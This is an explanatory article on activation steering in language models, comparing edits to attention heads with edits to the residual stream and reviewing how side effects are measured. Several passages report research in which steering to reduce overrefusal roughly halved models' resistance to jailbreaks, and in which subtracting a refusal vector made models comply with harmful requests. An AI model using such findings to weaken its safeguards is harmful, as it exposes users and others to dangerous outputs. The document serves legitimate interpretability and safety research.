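# Steering a few components or the whole residual stream: precision and side effects in language model control

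## What is the difference between steering a component and steering the residual stream?

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior while it runs by adding a vector to some of its activations, the intermediate vectors the model computes as it processes a prompt and predicts the next word. The weights, which are the numbers set during training, stay the same. Researchers have used steering to flip the sentiment of a text and to give a model a persona. It takes far less compute than retraining, but it often has unintended effects. One proposed fix is to add the vector in fewer places.

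Suppose an assistant answers "How old is the Colosseum?" with one plain, correct sentence, and its operators want the answer to be funny. The change from plain to funny is the target effect. Any other change, such as a wrong date or a reply that becomes incoherent halfway through, is a side effect.

### Tokens, layers and the running sum

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token gets a vector, which a stack of layers refines. Each numbered layer, such as layer 20, contains one attention layer and one MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network). Attention brings in information only from the current and earlier token positions, while the MLP layer works on each position separately. After the last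 layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the end of the text into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

Neither kind of layer overwrites the vector that it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on. The running total at a token position is the residual stream, a way of describing these models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out. On their account the stream is simply the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. It does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. If $h_\ell$ stands for the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, then

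$$h^{\text{mid}}_\ell = h_\ell + \text{Attn}(h_\ell)$$

$$h_{\ell+1} = h^{\text{mid}}_\ell + \text{MLP}(h^{\text{mid}}_\ell)$$

These equations leave out normalisation, a rescaling step. According to Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, modern models normalise the input to each attention or MLP layer, so normalisation changes what the layer receives but not how its output is added to the residual stream.

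The attention layer's output is a sum too. Inside it, several attention heads work in parallel. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, divide a head's job into two: one pair of matrices determines which positions the head attends to, and another determines what it carries over from them. In practice the head turns the stream at each available position into a shorter vector, takes a weighted average of those, and multiplies the result by an output matrix that brings it back to the full width of the stream. Most software does this last step for all heads at once, by laying their results end to end and multiplying by one large matrix $W^O$. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting the large matrix into one slice per head gives the same answer:

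$$\text{Attn}(h) = [o_1; \dots; o_H]\,W^O = \sum_{i=1}^{H} o_i W^O_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the result of head $i$ and $W^O_i$ is that head's slice of the output matrix, so each head adds to the stream separately. Ferrando and colleagues similarly write an MLP layer's output as a sum over neurons, in which each neuron's activation multiplies one fixed vector. "Component" means any part that adds to the stream, whether an attention head, an MLP layer, or a single neuron or dimension within one.

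This means that whatever marks a reply as funny in the assistant's residual stream came either from the tokens or from particular components that added it. In principle, one can try to identify which.

### Making the vector and adding it

A steering vector is a vector that someone adds to activations at run time to make a behaviour more or less likely. The commonest recipe needs two groups of examples. For humour, the first group might be answers that the model gave under an instruction to be playful, and the second its answers to the same questions under a neutral instruction; Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, the study of "style heads" that prompted much of the present argument, built their vectors this way for humour and five other traits. The steering vector is the mean activation over the first group $T$ minus the mean over the second group $N$:

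$$v = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

This method is called difference-in-means. Whatever the two groups share, such as being in English or about Rome, roughly cancels, and what remains points from plain towards funny. Any other difference between the groups also affects the direction, so if the playful answers were longer, part of $v$ represents length. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) lists the choices that determine the direction: the groups, the token positions that supply the activations, and the rule for normalising the result.

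Steering then adds a multiple of the vector to the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α is the steering strength. A positive α should make the assistant funnier and a negative α should make it less funny, but the sign does not always have the expected effect. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tried both signs on a development set and kept whichever worked better, rather than assuming that subtracting a behaviour's direction would reduce that behaviour. At α = 0 the model runs as usual, which provides a control.

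α rarely means the same thing in different papers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) first scales $v$ to length one, so its α is the size of the push. With the raw difference-in-means, α = 1 moves an activation by the whole average gap between the two groups, however large that gap is. The equation also doesn't specify where to apply the push. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) writes the equation with two indices on $h$, one for the layer and one for the position in the text, and the experimenter has to choose both.

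One tool for localisation, the search for the components responsible for a behaviour, is the linear probe. This is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a reply is humorous, from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. High accuracy shows that the activation correlates with the property, but doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on a similar prompt and records how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure step by step. Suppose one prompt tells an assistant to be playful and the other gives it plain instructions. If copying one attention head's activation from the playful run into the plain run makes the assistant start joking, that activation was enough to cause the jokes in that context.

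### Where the vector can go in

The residual stream is the most common place to steer, as Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, report in their review of the field, and recent work has moved towards heads and MLP layers. Some sizes help to show what is at stake. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model that Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, use for their illustrations, the output of an MLP layer has 4,096 numbers and the output of a head has 128. The stream has to be as wide as the MLP output that it absorbs, and 4,096 divided by 128 gives 32 heads to a layer. From broad to narrow, the options for the humour vector are these:

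1. The residual stream after the MLP layer. The vector joins the total once the layer has finished, and the next layer's attention is the first computation to meet it. It can shift all 4,096 numbers at that position. Because $v$ comes from the stream itself, it contains the difference between funny and plain answers as it has built up over every layer so far.

2. The residual stream after the attention layer. The width is the same. The vector now lacks the current MLP layer's contribution, and that MLP layer processes the shifted stream.

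3. The whole attention output, before the model adds it to the stream. Here $v$ is the difference in what this layer's 32 heads put in when the answer is funny. It leaves out the difference that earlier layers had already placed in the stream.

4. Selected heads. Each chosen head gets a vector of its own, 128 numbers long, and the remaining heads in the layer keep their outputs. Steering three heads means changing 384 numbers per token.

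5. Single dimensions, that is, one number within an activation. Feng and colleagues observe that when a matrix multiplies an activation, each number in the activation acts as the coefficient of one column of the matrix. Raising a single number in a head's result therefore adds more of one fixed vector to the stream. For the assistant, that vector may favour jokes, or something quite unrelated.

The vectors at the first four sites fit inside one another. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so if $v(\cdot)$ stands for the difference-in-means of whatever is in the brackets, the update equations give

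$$v(h_{\ell+1}) = v(h_\ell) + \sum_{i=1}^{H} v(o_i)\,W^O_i + v(\text{MLP}(h^{\text{mid}}_\ell))$$

The left side of the equation is the vector for the first site. Removing the last term on the right gives the vector for the second site, and removing $v(h_\ell)$ as well gives the vector for the third. Steering three heads keeps only three terms of the sum.

A head's result reaches the rest of the model only by passing through its slice of the output matrix and joining the residual stream. Adding $\alpha v(o_i)$ to head $i$ therefore has exactly the same effect as adding $\alpha v(o_i) W^O_i$ to the stream after attention, at the same layer and position (in models that normalise only the inputs to their layers). The humour edit changes 128 numbers in the head, and its effect can spread over all 4,096 in the stream, where every later layer can pick it up. It can spread only along the directions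 that head is able to write to, but calling such an edit "surgical" tends to obscure this spread. Steering a component thus differs from steering the stream at that point only in the vector added, and the narrow edit uses a more selective vector.

Jafari and colleagues make a common argument against broad edits: changing the residual stream can affect many later computations at once, which limits how specific the control is. They are right, but by the identity just given, editing a head carries the same risk. The risk is smaller only if the part of the vector that the head edit keeps overlaps less with what later layers use for other purposes, such as giving the correct age of the Colosseum.

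### Four senses of breadth

So far, "narrow" and "broad" have referred mostly to components. Intervention breadth (how much an edit covers) has at least four senses, and an edit can be narrow in one and broad in another.

Steering methods differ in how many components, layers, and dimensions they change. A method can edit three attention heads, all 32, or the residual stream, which collects the output of every component. The number of layers is a separate choice. *MetaSteer*, for example, trains small changes to the attention matrices in every layer, so it edits only one type of component but covers the full depth of the model. The number of dimensions is how many of the numbers in an activation the edit shifts.

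The fourth sense concerns token positions, which papers on heads and streams seldom discuss at length. Two experiments can both steer the residual stream at a single layer and still differ widely in the positions they steer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* adds the vector only at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins. *From Behavior to Mechanism* adds it at layer 40 at every token position. Applied to the assistant, the first design steers towards humour once, before the first word of the reply. The second does so at every token, including the one where the reply has to state a number of years.

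An edit can be narrow in one sense and broad in another. Steering three attention heads in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat changes 384 numbers per token, or 115,200 over a 300-token reply. Steering the full width of the residual stream at one token changes 4,096. The head edit would normally be called the narrower of the two, but it changes about 28 times as many numbers. A claim that side effects grow with breadth is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies how breadth is measured.

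An ordinary instruction to be funny also affects a model unevenly across token positions and layers. Experiments in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) traced how a steering prompt changes a model's activations and found that the size of the change varied a good deal from one token position to another. In all three models tested, some layers added almost no change of their own except at the first few tokens of the question, and these layers alternated with layers that added more. Adding a constant αv at every position is therefore cruder than the prompt it replaces, whichever component receives it.

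Steering strength is separate from all four. Steering a few heads with a large α can move the model further than steering the whole stream with a small one, so the case for narrow edits is hard to settle by inspection. Izawa and colleagues claim that editing fewer components gives equal control with fewer side effects. On this view, steering three well-chosen heads would make the Colosseum answer just as funny as a residual-stream vector does, and the answer would be more likely to keep the date. They suppose that the stream contains a lot of material unrelated to the trait and that steering there amplifies it. If so, the terms in the sum above that a narrow edit leaves out would be mostly noise.

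Steering a few heads may not cause fewer side effects than steering the whole residual stream. If the discarded terms carry much of the humour, the heads need a larger α to compensate, and a hard push along a few directions could damage the reply as much as a gentle push along many, or more. Some behaviours have more than one source. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which contribute little until a researcher disables the heads that normally perform a task, and then take over most of it. Izawa and colleagues found that steering heads worked better in most of their comparisons, but steering the residual stream after attention worked better in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for amplifying traits such as malice or sycophancy. Only a comparison at equal funniness can show which method has fewer side effects, since any edit will leave the date alone if it is weak enough.

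## How are side effects measured, and which measures miss them?

A steering vector that makes an assistant funnier can harm its answers in several ways. The text may become less coherent, or the model may lose knowledge or reasoning ability. It may stop following instructions, for instance by writing a paragraph when the user asked for one sentence. Related behaviours may also change, such as how much the assistant flatters the user or how often it refuses dangerous requests. These kinds of damage need different tests, and a model can do well on one while failing another badly.

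For knowledge, steering papers often use MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, tests reasoning. IFEval tests instruction following with requests that a program can check, such as a word limit. The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which comes from the probability $p$ that a language model assigns to each of the $n$ tokens in a text:

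$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity is calculated with a formula and is low when text is predictable. Coherence has no such formula, so researchers have another language model read the question and the reply and score how coherent the reply is.

The judge's instructions determine what that score covers. Izawa and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate each reply from 0 to 100, where 0 means the text isn't valid English, 50 means it rambles, and 100 means it shows no sign of confusion. They also told it to ignore whether the answer was correct. A clear reply with a factual error, such as a joke that puts the Colosseum in the wrong century, could therefore score 100.

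### Steady benchmarks and collapsing text

Izawa and colleagues steered the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at one layer to amplify or suppress a trait, raising the strength step by step. Coherence fell in both cases, but it fell earlier and faster when they amplified the trait, which pushes the model towards text it would rarely produce without steering.

In one of their examples, they told Qwen to be humorous, asked it how to recycle household items, and also added the humour vector. At α = 0 the reply scored 87.9 for humour and 78.3 for coherence. At α = 1 humour rose only to 91.2, while coherence fell to 45.6. At α = 1.5 coherence was 10.7, and by α = 2.5 the reply was mostly the word "like" repeated, with a humour score of 55.9. Past a certain strength, then, steering reduces the target trait as well as coherence. In a matching example for the "passionate"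 trait, coherence fell only from 94.4 to 91.9 at α = 1, so a strength that barely affects coherence for one trait can sharply reduce it for another.

MMLU missed this almost completely. Accuracy fell by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. A likely reason is that a multiple-choice question needs only one letter, while the recycling reply went wrong over a long run of tokens, each building on the last.

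Izawa and colleagues measured perplexity by feeding the steered replies back into the unsteered model. In Qwen, perplexity rose about as much under suppression as under amplification, although coherence suffered far more under amplification. In Llama, it rose sharply under amplification and roughly followed the loss of coherence, so it can be of some use. But perplexity measures surprise, which is a poor stand-in for quality here because a good joke is surprising and the tenth "like" in a row is easy to predict.

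IFEval scores fell only modestly, and coherence collapsed at lower steering strengths than those at which they fell, so a researcher who tracked only IFEval would notice the problem late. Unchanged scores on all three benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a steered model still writes well, and many claims that steering is harmless rely on benchmarks like these.

### Related behaviour and hostile prompts

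Even perfectly coherent replies can hide a side effect. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, use the word "specificity" for how far an intervention changes only its target, and they divide it into three dimensions:

- General specificity: the model keeps its fluency and its performance on unrelated tasks.
- Control specificity: the model keeps behaviours closely related to the target.
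- Robust specificity: the model keeps those related behaviours when the inputs change, for example when a user is trying to trick it.

For the humorous assistant, the first might mean that it can still do arithmetic, the second that it stays serious when someone asks for help with a eulogy, and the third that it stays serious even if the grieving user's message is full of jokes. Goyal and Daumé report the change in any metric $m$ as $\Delta = m(\mathcal{M}') - m(\mathcal{M})$, the steered model's score minus the unsteered model's score.

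Their main experiment concerned overrefusal, the habit of rejecting harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tried five steering methods on four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The target was more compliance with such requests, and the related behaviour was refusal of truly harmful ones. For the robustness test they put 25 jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards, in front of 100 harmful requests. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a difference-in-means vector are typical:

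| Test | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmless requests that sound harmful | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Same, on a harder set from another source | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Safe on plain harmful requests | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Safe on harmful requests with a jailbreak | 0.55 | 0.27 |

Safety under jailbreaks fell by half, as the last row of the table shows, although most of the other results look good. Across the five methods, the drop was between 0.19 and 0.30 on this model and at most 0.18 on the other three.

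Goyal and Daumé also tried to protect refusal directly by adding harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the examples that define the vector. For difference-in-means on this model, the loss under jailbreaks was 0.28 both with and without that protection. They suggest that a jailbreak in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct moves the activation for a harmful request towards the region where harmless requests lie, so a vector that makes the model comply more readily with requests that look harmless also works on the disguised request.

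The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, which steered models to rely on a supplied passage over what they had learned in training. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, difference-in-means raised accuracy with an updated passage from 0.35 to 0.52. Accuracy barely changed with no passage, but it fell from 0.46 to 0.25 with a distracting passage, such as a sentence about the 1996 basketball champions when the question was about 1994.

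All five methods edited the hidden state rather than selected heads, so the experiments don't compare broad edits with narrow ones and can't show whether a head edit would have kept the safeguards. They do show the need to test robustness. Of the twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, eight checked general abilities, two checked closely related behaviour at least in part, and none checked robustness.

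### Mapping effects across many behaviours

Goyal and Daumé knew which related behaviour to watch, but with a new steering vector it's often unclear where to look. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 behaviours, from concision to the detection of harmful intent, and measured how steering each one changed all the others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

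For each behaviour, they found the range of steering strengths over which the text did not degenerate. They then generated replies at five strengths within that range, had a judge model score every reply on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4, and fitted a straight line to the scores. The slope of the line, averaged over prompts, is one entry in their "cross-effect matrix". A full matrix requires about 128,000 replies per model. Because the design excludes degenerate text, the side effects it measures are separate from the collapse that Izawa and colleagues describe.

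Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour, and the median side effect shifted the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering Gemma-3-4B to take more initiative changed 36 other behaviours. Random vectors moved scores by only about 0.007, which suggests that side effects come from what a steering vector contains and that the residual stream tolerates random changes fairly well, at least at these strengths. A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Steering tended to make replies either more elaborate or more terse, and many other behaviours changed as well.

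Side effects between two behaviours often ran in only one direction, or had opposite signs in the two directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs.

Researchers often guess whether a steering vector will disturb another behaviour by computing its cosine similarity to that behaviour's vector, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. But the similarity of A to B equals the similarity of B to A, so it cannot predict cases where A's effect on B and B's effect on A have opposite signs. In tests on behaviours held out from the fit, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of its variants reached 23%.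 Similarity to the refusal direction didn't correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal, so a low similarity is poor evidence that a vector doesn't affect refusal.

Ong and colleagues did better with a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. From ordinary unsteered text they trained a linear probe $r_j$ for each behaviour $j$, and a matrix $W$ that predicts the activation a few layers later from the activation at the steering layer. The predicted effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is then

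$$\hat{M}_{ij} = \langle W v_i,\, r_j \rangle$$

The method carries the steering vector $v_i$ forward through the model and measures how far the result points towards $j$. It got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time for the tenth of effects it predicted would be largest, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It predicted the size of effects less accurately than a simple list of which behaviours tend to move. It could help someone decide what to test, but it doesn't replace testing.

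Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, looked at fewer behaviours and chose them for their bearing on safety. They steered three models to be more harmful, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, and tested each steered model on 17 datasets that also covered reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as sycophancy. Their summary measure, entanglement, is the root mean square change over the datasets $D$ outside the target:

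$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

Squaring the changes keeps gains and losses from cancelling out. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 10. The measure therefore counts improvements as side effects and doesn't show whether a change is bad.

Siu and colleagues found that social behaviours and moral or political judgement changed most, whichever target they steered. In the worst case, a social behaviour degraded by 76%. Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2%, so testing only reasoning would have shown almost no side effects. The direction of some shifts was hard to predict. For example, steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left but Llama-3.1-8B's to the right.

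Average scores can also be misleading about the behavior that steering is meant to change. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compared steering against social bias in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, and in fine-tuned ones. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned models. This difference was not visible in aggregate bias scores.

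Suppose, for example, that a model completes 100 sentences, 50 with a stereotype, 30 with its opposite and 20 with something irrelevant. A score that counts stereotypes as a share of the first two groups gives 50/80, or 62.5%. If steering turns all 20 irrelevant answers into counter-stereotypes, the score improves to 50/100, or 50%, even though the model still produces 50 stereotypes. Reporting the three counts separately would reveal this.

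### Comparing methods at equal control

Even with a good measure of side effects, a researcher learns very little from comparing two steering methods at the same strength α, because the same α can be a strong push at one site and a weak one at another. Izawa and colleagues used a strength of 7.5 for single heads and 2.5 for whole attention and MLP outputs.

Goyal and Daumé's results show how a method with little effect on its target can look safe. Of the five methods they tested on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a supervised steering vector trained directly on the desired replies reduced safety under jailbreaks the least, by 0.05 compared with 0.12 to 0.18 for the others. But it also had little effect on its target, compliance with harmless requests, which rose by just 0.04 on one test set and fell slightly on the other. It also cut MMLU accuracy from 0.62 to 0.33, so it would be a mistake to call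 it the safest of the five.

Dividing the target effect by the side effects, as Siu and colleagues do, only partly solves the problem, because a small target effect with a tiny side effect still gives a high ratio. One of their methods, LAT, had a ratio of 8.70 for reducing bias in Qwen-2.5-7B, among the highest in their results, although all bias interventions had effectiveness below 20%. The ratio also doesn't show what would happen at a higher steering strength.

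The better approach is to run each method at many strengths and plot the target effect against the side effect. The best points form the method's trade-off curve. One can then ask how funny each method makes the assistant at the same level of coherence. Since curves may cross, Izawa and colleagues reduce each one to a single number, which they use to rank five places for adding the vector. Let $P$ be the set of points for one method, each with a trait score $t$ and a coherence score $c$. The best trait score available at coherence $c$ or better is

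$$t_P(c) = \max\{\,t' : (t', c') \in P,\ c' \ge c\,\}$$

and the method's score is the average of this over an allowed range of coherence:

$$\text{Score}_\tau(P) = \frac{1}{c_{\max} - \tau}\int_{\tau}^{c_{\max}} t_P(c)\,dc$$

The floor τ is the lowest coherence the experimenter will accept, which Izawa and colleagues set at 80. They find the highest coherence each method reaches and set the ceiling $c_{\max}$ to the lowest of these values, so that every method has a point at or above it.

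For example, suppose that a method reaches three points as its strength rises: trait 20 with coherence 95, trait 50 with coherence 85, and trait 80 with coherence 70. Let the floor be 80 and the ceiling 95. For any coherence requirement between 80 and 85, the best available trait score is 50. Between 85 and 95 it is 20. The third point is the funniest, but it lies below the floor and counts for nothing. The score is

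$$\frac{5 \times 50 + 10 \times 20}{15} = 30$$

The score depends on choices unrelated to the method. Lowering the floor to 65 would admit the third point and raise the score to 45. A finer search would also raise it, but by less. With the original floor, testing one more strength and finding trait 45 with coherence 90 would bring the score to about 38. Using the same list of strengths for every method could therefore slightly favour those whose effect grows slowly with α, because more of their points fall inside the allowed range. Izawa and colleagues report that the effect of head edits does grow more slowly. Their appendix repeats the comparison with a lower envelope, which is a useful check.

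The score also covers only one side effect at a time. Izawa and colleagues drew further curves against MMLU, perplexity and IFEval, but none of these measures safety under jailbreaks, which would need its own curve.

### How reliable is the judge?

Trait and coherence scores both come from a language model, so the curve's reliability depends on how accurately that model judges replies. Izawa and colleagues checked their judge model against three human readers, who picked the more coherent reply in each pair. The readers agreed with the judge 91.7% of the time overall, and 80% of the time for the "evil" and "loser" traits.

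The human check used only easy pairs, in which one reply had a coherence score above 80 and the other scored between 10 and 30. The trade-off score is an average over the range above 80, so it depends on whether the judge can distinguish an 84 from a 92, which the human check didn't test. The readers also noticed that low-coherence replies often had words in capitals and few line breaks, especially for the humorous, passionate and sycophantic traits, so the judge may be partly penalising layout.

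Under the coherence instructions, a reply can score 100 only if it contains no hallucinations, but the judge is also told to ignore whether the answer is correct. This makes the coherence score hard to separate from the hallucination trait score, because a reply that scores high on the trait by fabricating facts might lose coherence points for doing so.

Simpler automatic measures miss other problems. Goyal and Daumé count a reply as compliant if it contains no refusal phrase such as "I am sorry", so a string of nonsense would count as compliant. They also report perplexity and benchmark scores, which would catch the worst cases, though perplexity failed to track coherence in Qwen.

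Ong and colleagues had a second judge from a different model family rescore part of their data, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the main judge's. But blind human ratings reproduced the main judge's ordering on only four of fifteen headline behaviours. A high correlation between two models can't show whether both are right or both learned similar biases from similar text. Ong and colleagues accept this and claim only that their results are consistent under these judges. Comparisons of steering sites need the same caution when methods differ by a few points on a judge's scale.

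## Why would a residual-stream edit disturb unrelated behaviour?

Izawa and colleagues blame the material that the residual stream collects from earlier layers, which includes representations of facts, places, dates and truthfulness as well as personality. Their explanation is the aggregation hypothesis: a steering vector taken from the stream has an off-target part as well as a target part, and α multiplies both:

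$$\alpha v = \alpha v_{\text{target}} + \alpha v_{\text{off}}$$

Unrelated material in the residual stream gets into the steering vector only if it differs between the two groups of examples, so its presence in the stream isn't enough to make the hypothesis true. Izawa and colleagues used the same 20 questions with five pairs of contrasting prompts, so the questions' subject matter mostly cancels out.

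But the prompts differ in more than the trait. One playful prompt put entertainment ahead of efficiency, while its neutral partner asked for clarity and directness, so the humour vector probably contains some wordiness. For the "passionate" trait, one target prompt allowed exclamation points and its partner banned them. Such differences come from the examples, so a vector taken from a single head can contain them too. The aggregation hypothesis must therefore be the narrower claim that the stream's vector has more off-target material per unit of humour than a well-chosen head's vector.

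### The same edit at two sites

In a model that normalises only the inputs to its layers (a "pre-norm" model), steering one head is equivalent to adding that head's projected vector to the stream after attention, as shown earlier. The same holds for several heads in one layer, because their contributions add up. If an experimenter steers a set $S$ of them, the stream after attention becomes

$$h^{\text{mid}\prime}_\ell = h^{\text{mid}}_\ell + \alpha u_S, \qquad u_S = \sum_{i \in S} v(o_i) W^O_i$$

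This is the equation for steering the residual stream with the fixed vector $u_S$, so steering the heads and steering the stream produce the same text, apart from rounding errors. Any advantage of steering heads must therefore come from the direction or size of the vector, not from the stream being a more fragile place to intervene.

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are both pre-norm models, so four of the five sites that Izawa and colleagues compared in them are really one site with four different vectors:

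| Condition | Vector added to the stream after attention |
|---|---|
| Stream after attention | Difference accumulated in earlier layers, plus all heads in this layer |
| Attention output | All heads in this layer |
| Selected heads | The three heads that contribute most to the trait |
| Selected and opposing heads | Those heads, plus one or two that point against the trait |

The fifth condition steers at a different site, after the MLP layer. That layer's MLP has already run by then, so the steering cannot change its output.

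An experimenter can copy any fixed edit to one layer's heads into the stream, but most edits to the stream can't be reproduced by editing a few heads. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, editing three heads can change the stream along at most 384 of its 4,096 dimensions. This limit rules out many possible side effects, but those 384 dimensions may also affect behaviour unrelated to humour.

### An illustration with two axes

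The following numbers are invented. Reduce the stream to two axes, where axis 1 is humour and axis 2 is something unrelated, such as how precisely the model states dates. The difference between funny and plain answers comes from three places:

| Source | Axis 1 (target) | Axis 2 (off-target) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers | 1 | 2 |
| Head A | 3 | 0 |
| Head B | 0.5 | 1 |
| Full residual vector | 4.5 | 3 |

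Suppose the assistant becomes funny enough when the stream moves by 9 along axis 1. Steering head A alone requires α = 3 and adds (9, 0). Steering with the full residual vector requires only α = 2 but adds (9, 6), so it also disturbs the dates. Head A has the larger α but the smaller side effect, which is another reason not to compare sites at equal strength.

Adding (9, 0) directly to the stream would work just as well as steering head A. Head A is useful only for finding that direction.

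The result reverses with different numbers. If the earlier layers contributed (1, −2), head A (3, 2) and head B (0.5, 0), the off-target parts would cancel in the total. Scaled to the same on-target effect, the full vector would add (9, 0) and head A alone would add (9, 6). Narrowing an edit can therefore remove components that cancel off-target effects as well as components that cause them.

Some kind of cancellation does happen in these models. Izawa and colleagues computed a separate persona vector for each attention and MLP output and found that neighbouring attention and MLP vectors point in opposite directions in the earlier layers. This stops at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and after that the vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. Izawa and colleagues don't report whether the parts that cancel belong to the trait or to something else.

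They also hypothesised that opposing heads, which push against the trait, might help keep the text coherent. In the first example, suppose a head C contributes (−1, 1). Steering A and C together gives (2, 1) per unit of strength, so a humour shift of 9 requires α = 4.5 and adds (9, 4.5). Head C cancels part of the humour shift and adds its full off-target effect. In the experiment, adding the opposing heads when amplifying humour in Qwen likewise lowered the trade-off score, from 60.7 to 41.1.

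### Do the earlier layers contribute mostly noise?

The equivalence also suggests a direct test of the aggregation hypothesis. The vector for the stream after attention is the vector for the attention output plus $v(h_\ell)$, the difference that earlier layers had already accumulated. If most of that term is noise, leaving it out should improve the trade-off between trait and coherence.

The results of Izawa and colleagues show no consistent improvement from leaving out the earlier layers. They report scores for two models and six traits, each amplified and suppressed. By the lower-envelope version of their score, leaving out the earlier layers helped in 12 of the 24 comparisons and hurt in the other 12. In Llama, it helped with suppression for five of the six traits but with amplification for only one. Amplifying humour in Llama scored 20.1 with the earlier layers and 8.7 without them, so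 the accumulated term evidently contained something useful.

By the same measure, steering the three selected heads did better than steering the whole attention output in 22 of the 24 comparisons. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from leaving out other heads in the same layer. This supports the idea that a more selective vector does less damage, but it doesn't fit the explanation that the damage comes from what earlier layers added to the residual stream.

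Steering after the MLP layer did worse than steering after attention in 21 of the 24 cases. This could be because the MLP's contribution to the steering vector is mostly unrelated to the target behaviour. But that MLP also processes the added vector only when steering is applied after attention, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

"Noise" may also be the wrong word for the off-target part of a steering vector. Ong and colleagues found that random vectors hardly changed behaviour, whereas vectors for real behaviours changed dozens of others. Side effects are therefore more likely to come from the parts of a vector that represent something in the model than from random parts.

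### Where the equivalence fails

Some models also normalise the output of the attention layer before adding it to the stream. If $y$ is the combined output of the heads, the layer then adds

$$\gamma' \odot \frac{y}{\text{RMS}(y)}$$

where RMS is the root mean square of the vector's entries, γ′ is a learned scale for each dimension, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Steering a head changes $y$ and therefore also changes the number that divides everything else in $y$. If the push is at right angles to $y$ and three times as long, the other heads' contributions shrink to about 32% of their former size. No fixed vector added to the stream would do that.

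This normalisation also limits the damage, because the layer's output stays about the same size however large α becomes. Izawa and colleagues found that gemma-3-12b-it, which has this design, stayed coherent even when steering brought the trait to its maximum, both for whole attention outputs and for single heads. The normalisation may explain this result, but they didn't test that explanation, and the model differs from Qwen and Llama in other ways too.

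Edits that depend on the input are a second exception. Doubling a head's output adds $o_i W^O_i$ to the stream, and zeroing it subtracts the same vector. This vector differs from token to token, so to make the same edit directly in the stream, the experimenter would have to compute a new vector at every position.

Edits to heads in several layers are also harder to copy with a residual-stream vector. If an experimenter steers heads in layers 14 and 20, the heads in layer 20 receive a stream already altered by the first edit and by the changes it causes in the layers between. A single vector at one layer can't reproduce this, but a separate fixed vector for each edited layer can, if it is added at the same token positions as the head edit.

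### Following a vector through the heads

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced what refusal vectors do after they enter the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Adding a refusal vector makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

When the steered stream reaches the next layer, normalisation comes first. For a steering vector $s$, the result splits into two terms:

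$$\text{Norm}(h + \alpha s) = \frac{h \odot \gamma}{\text{RMS}(h + \alpha s)} + \frac{\alpha\, s \odot \gamma}{\text{RMS}(h + \alpha s)}$$

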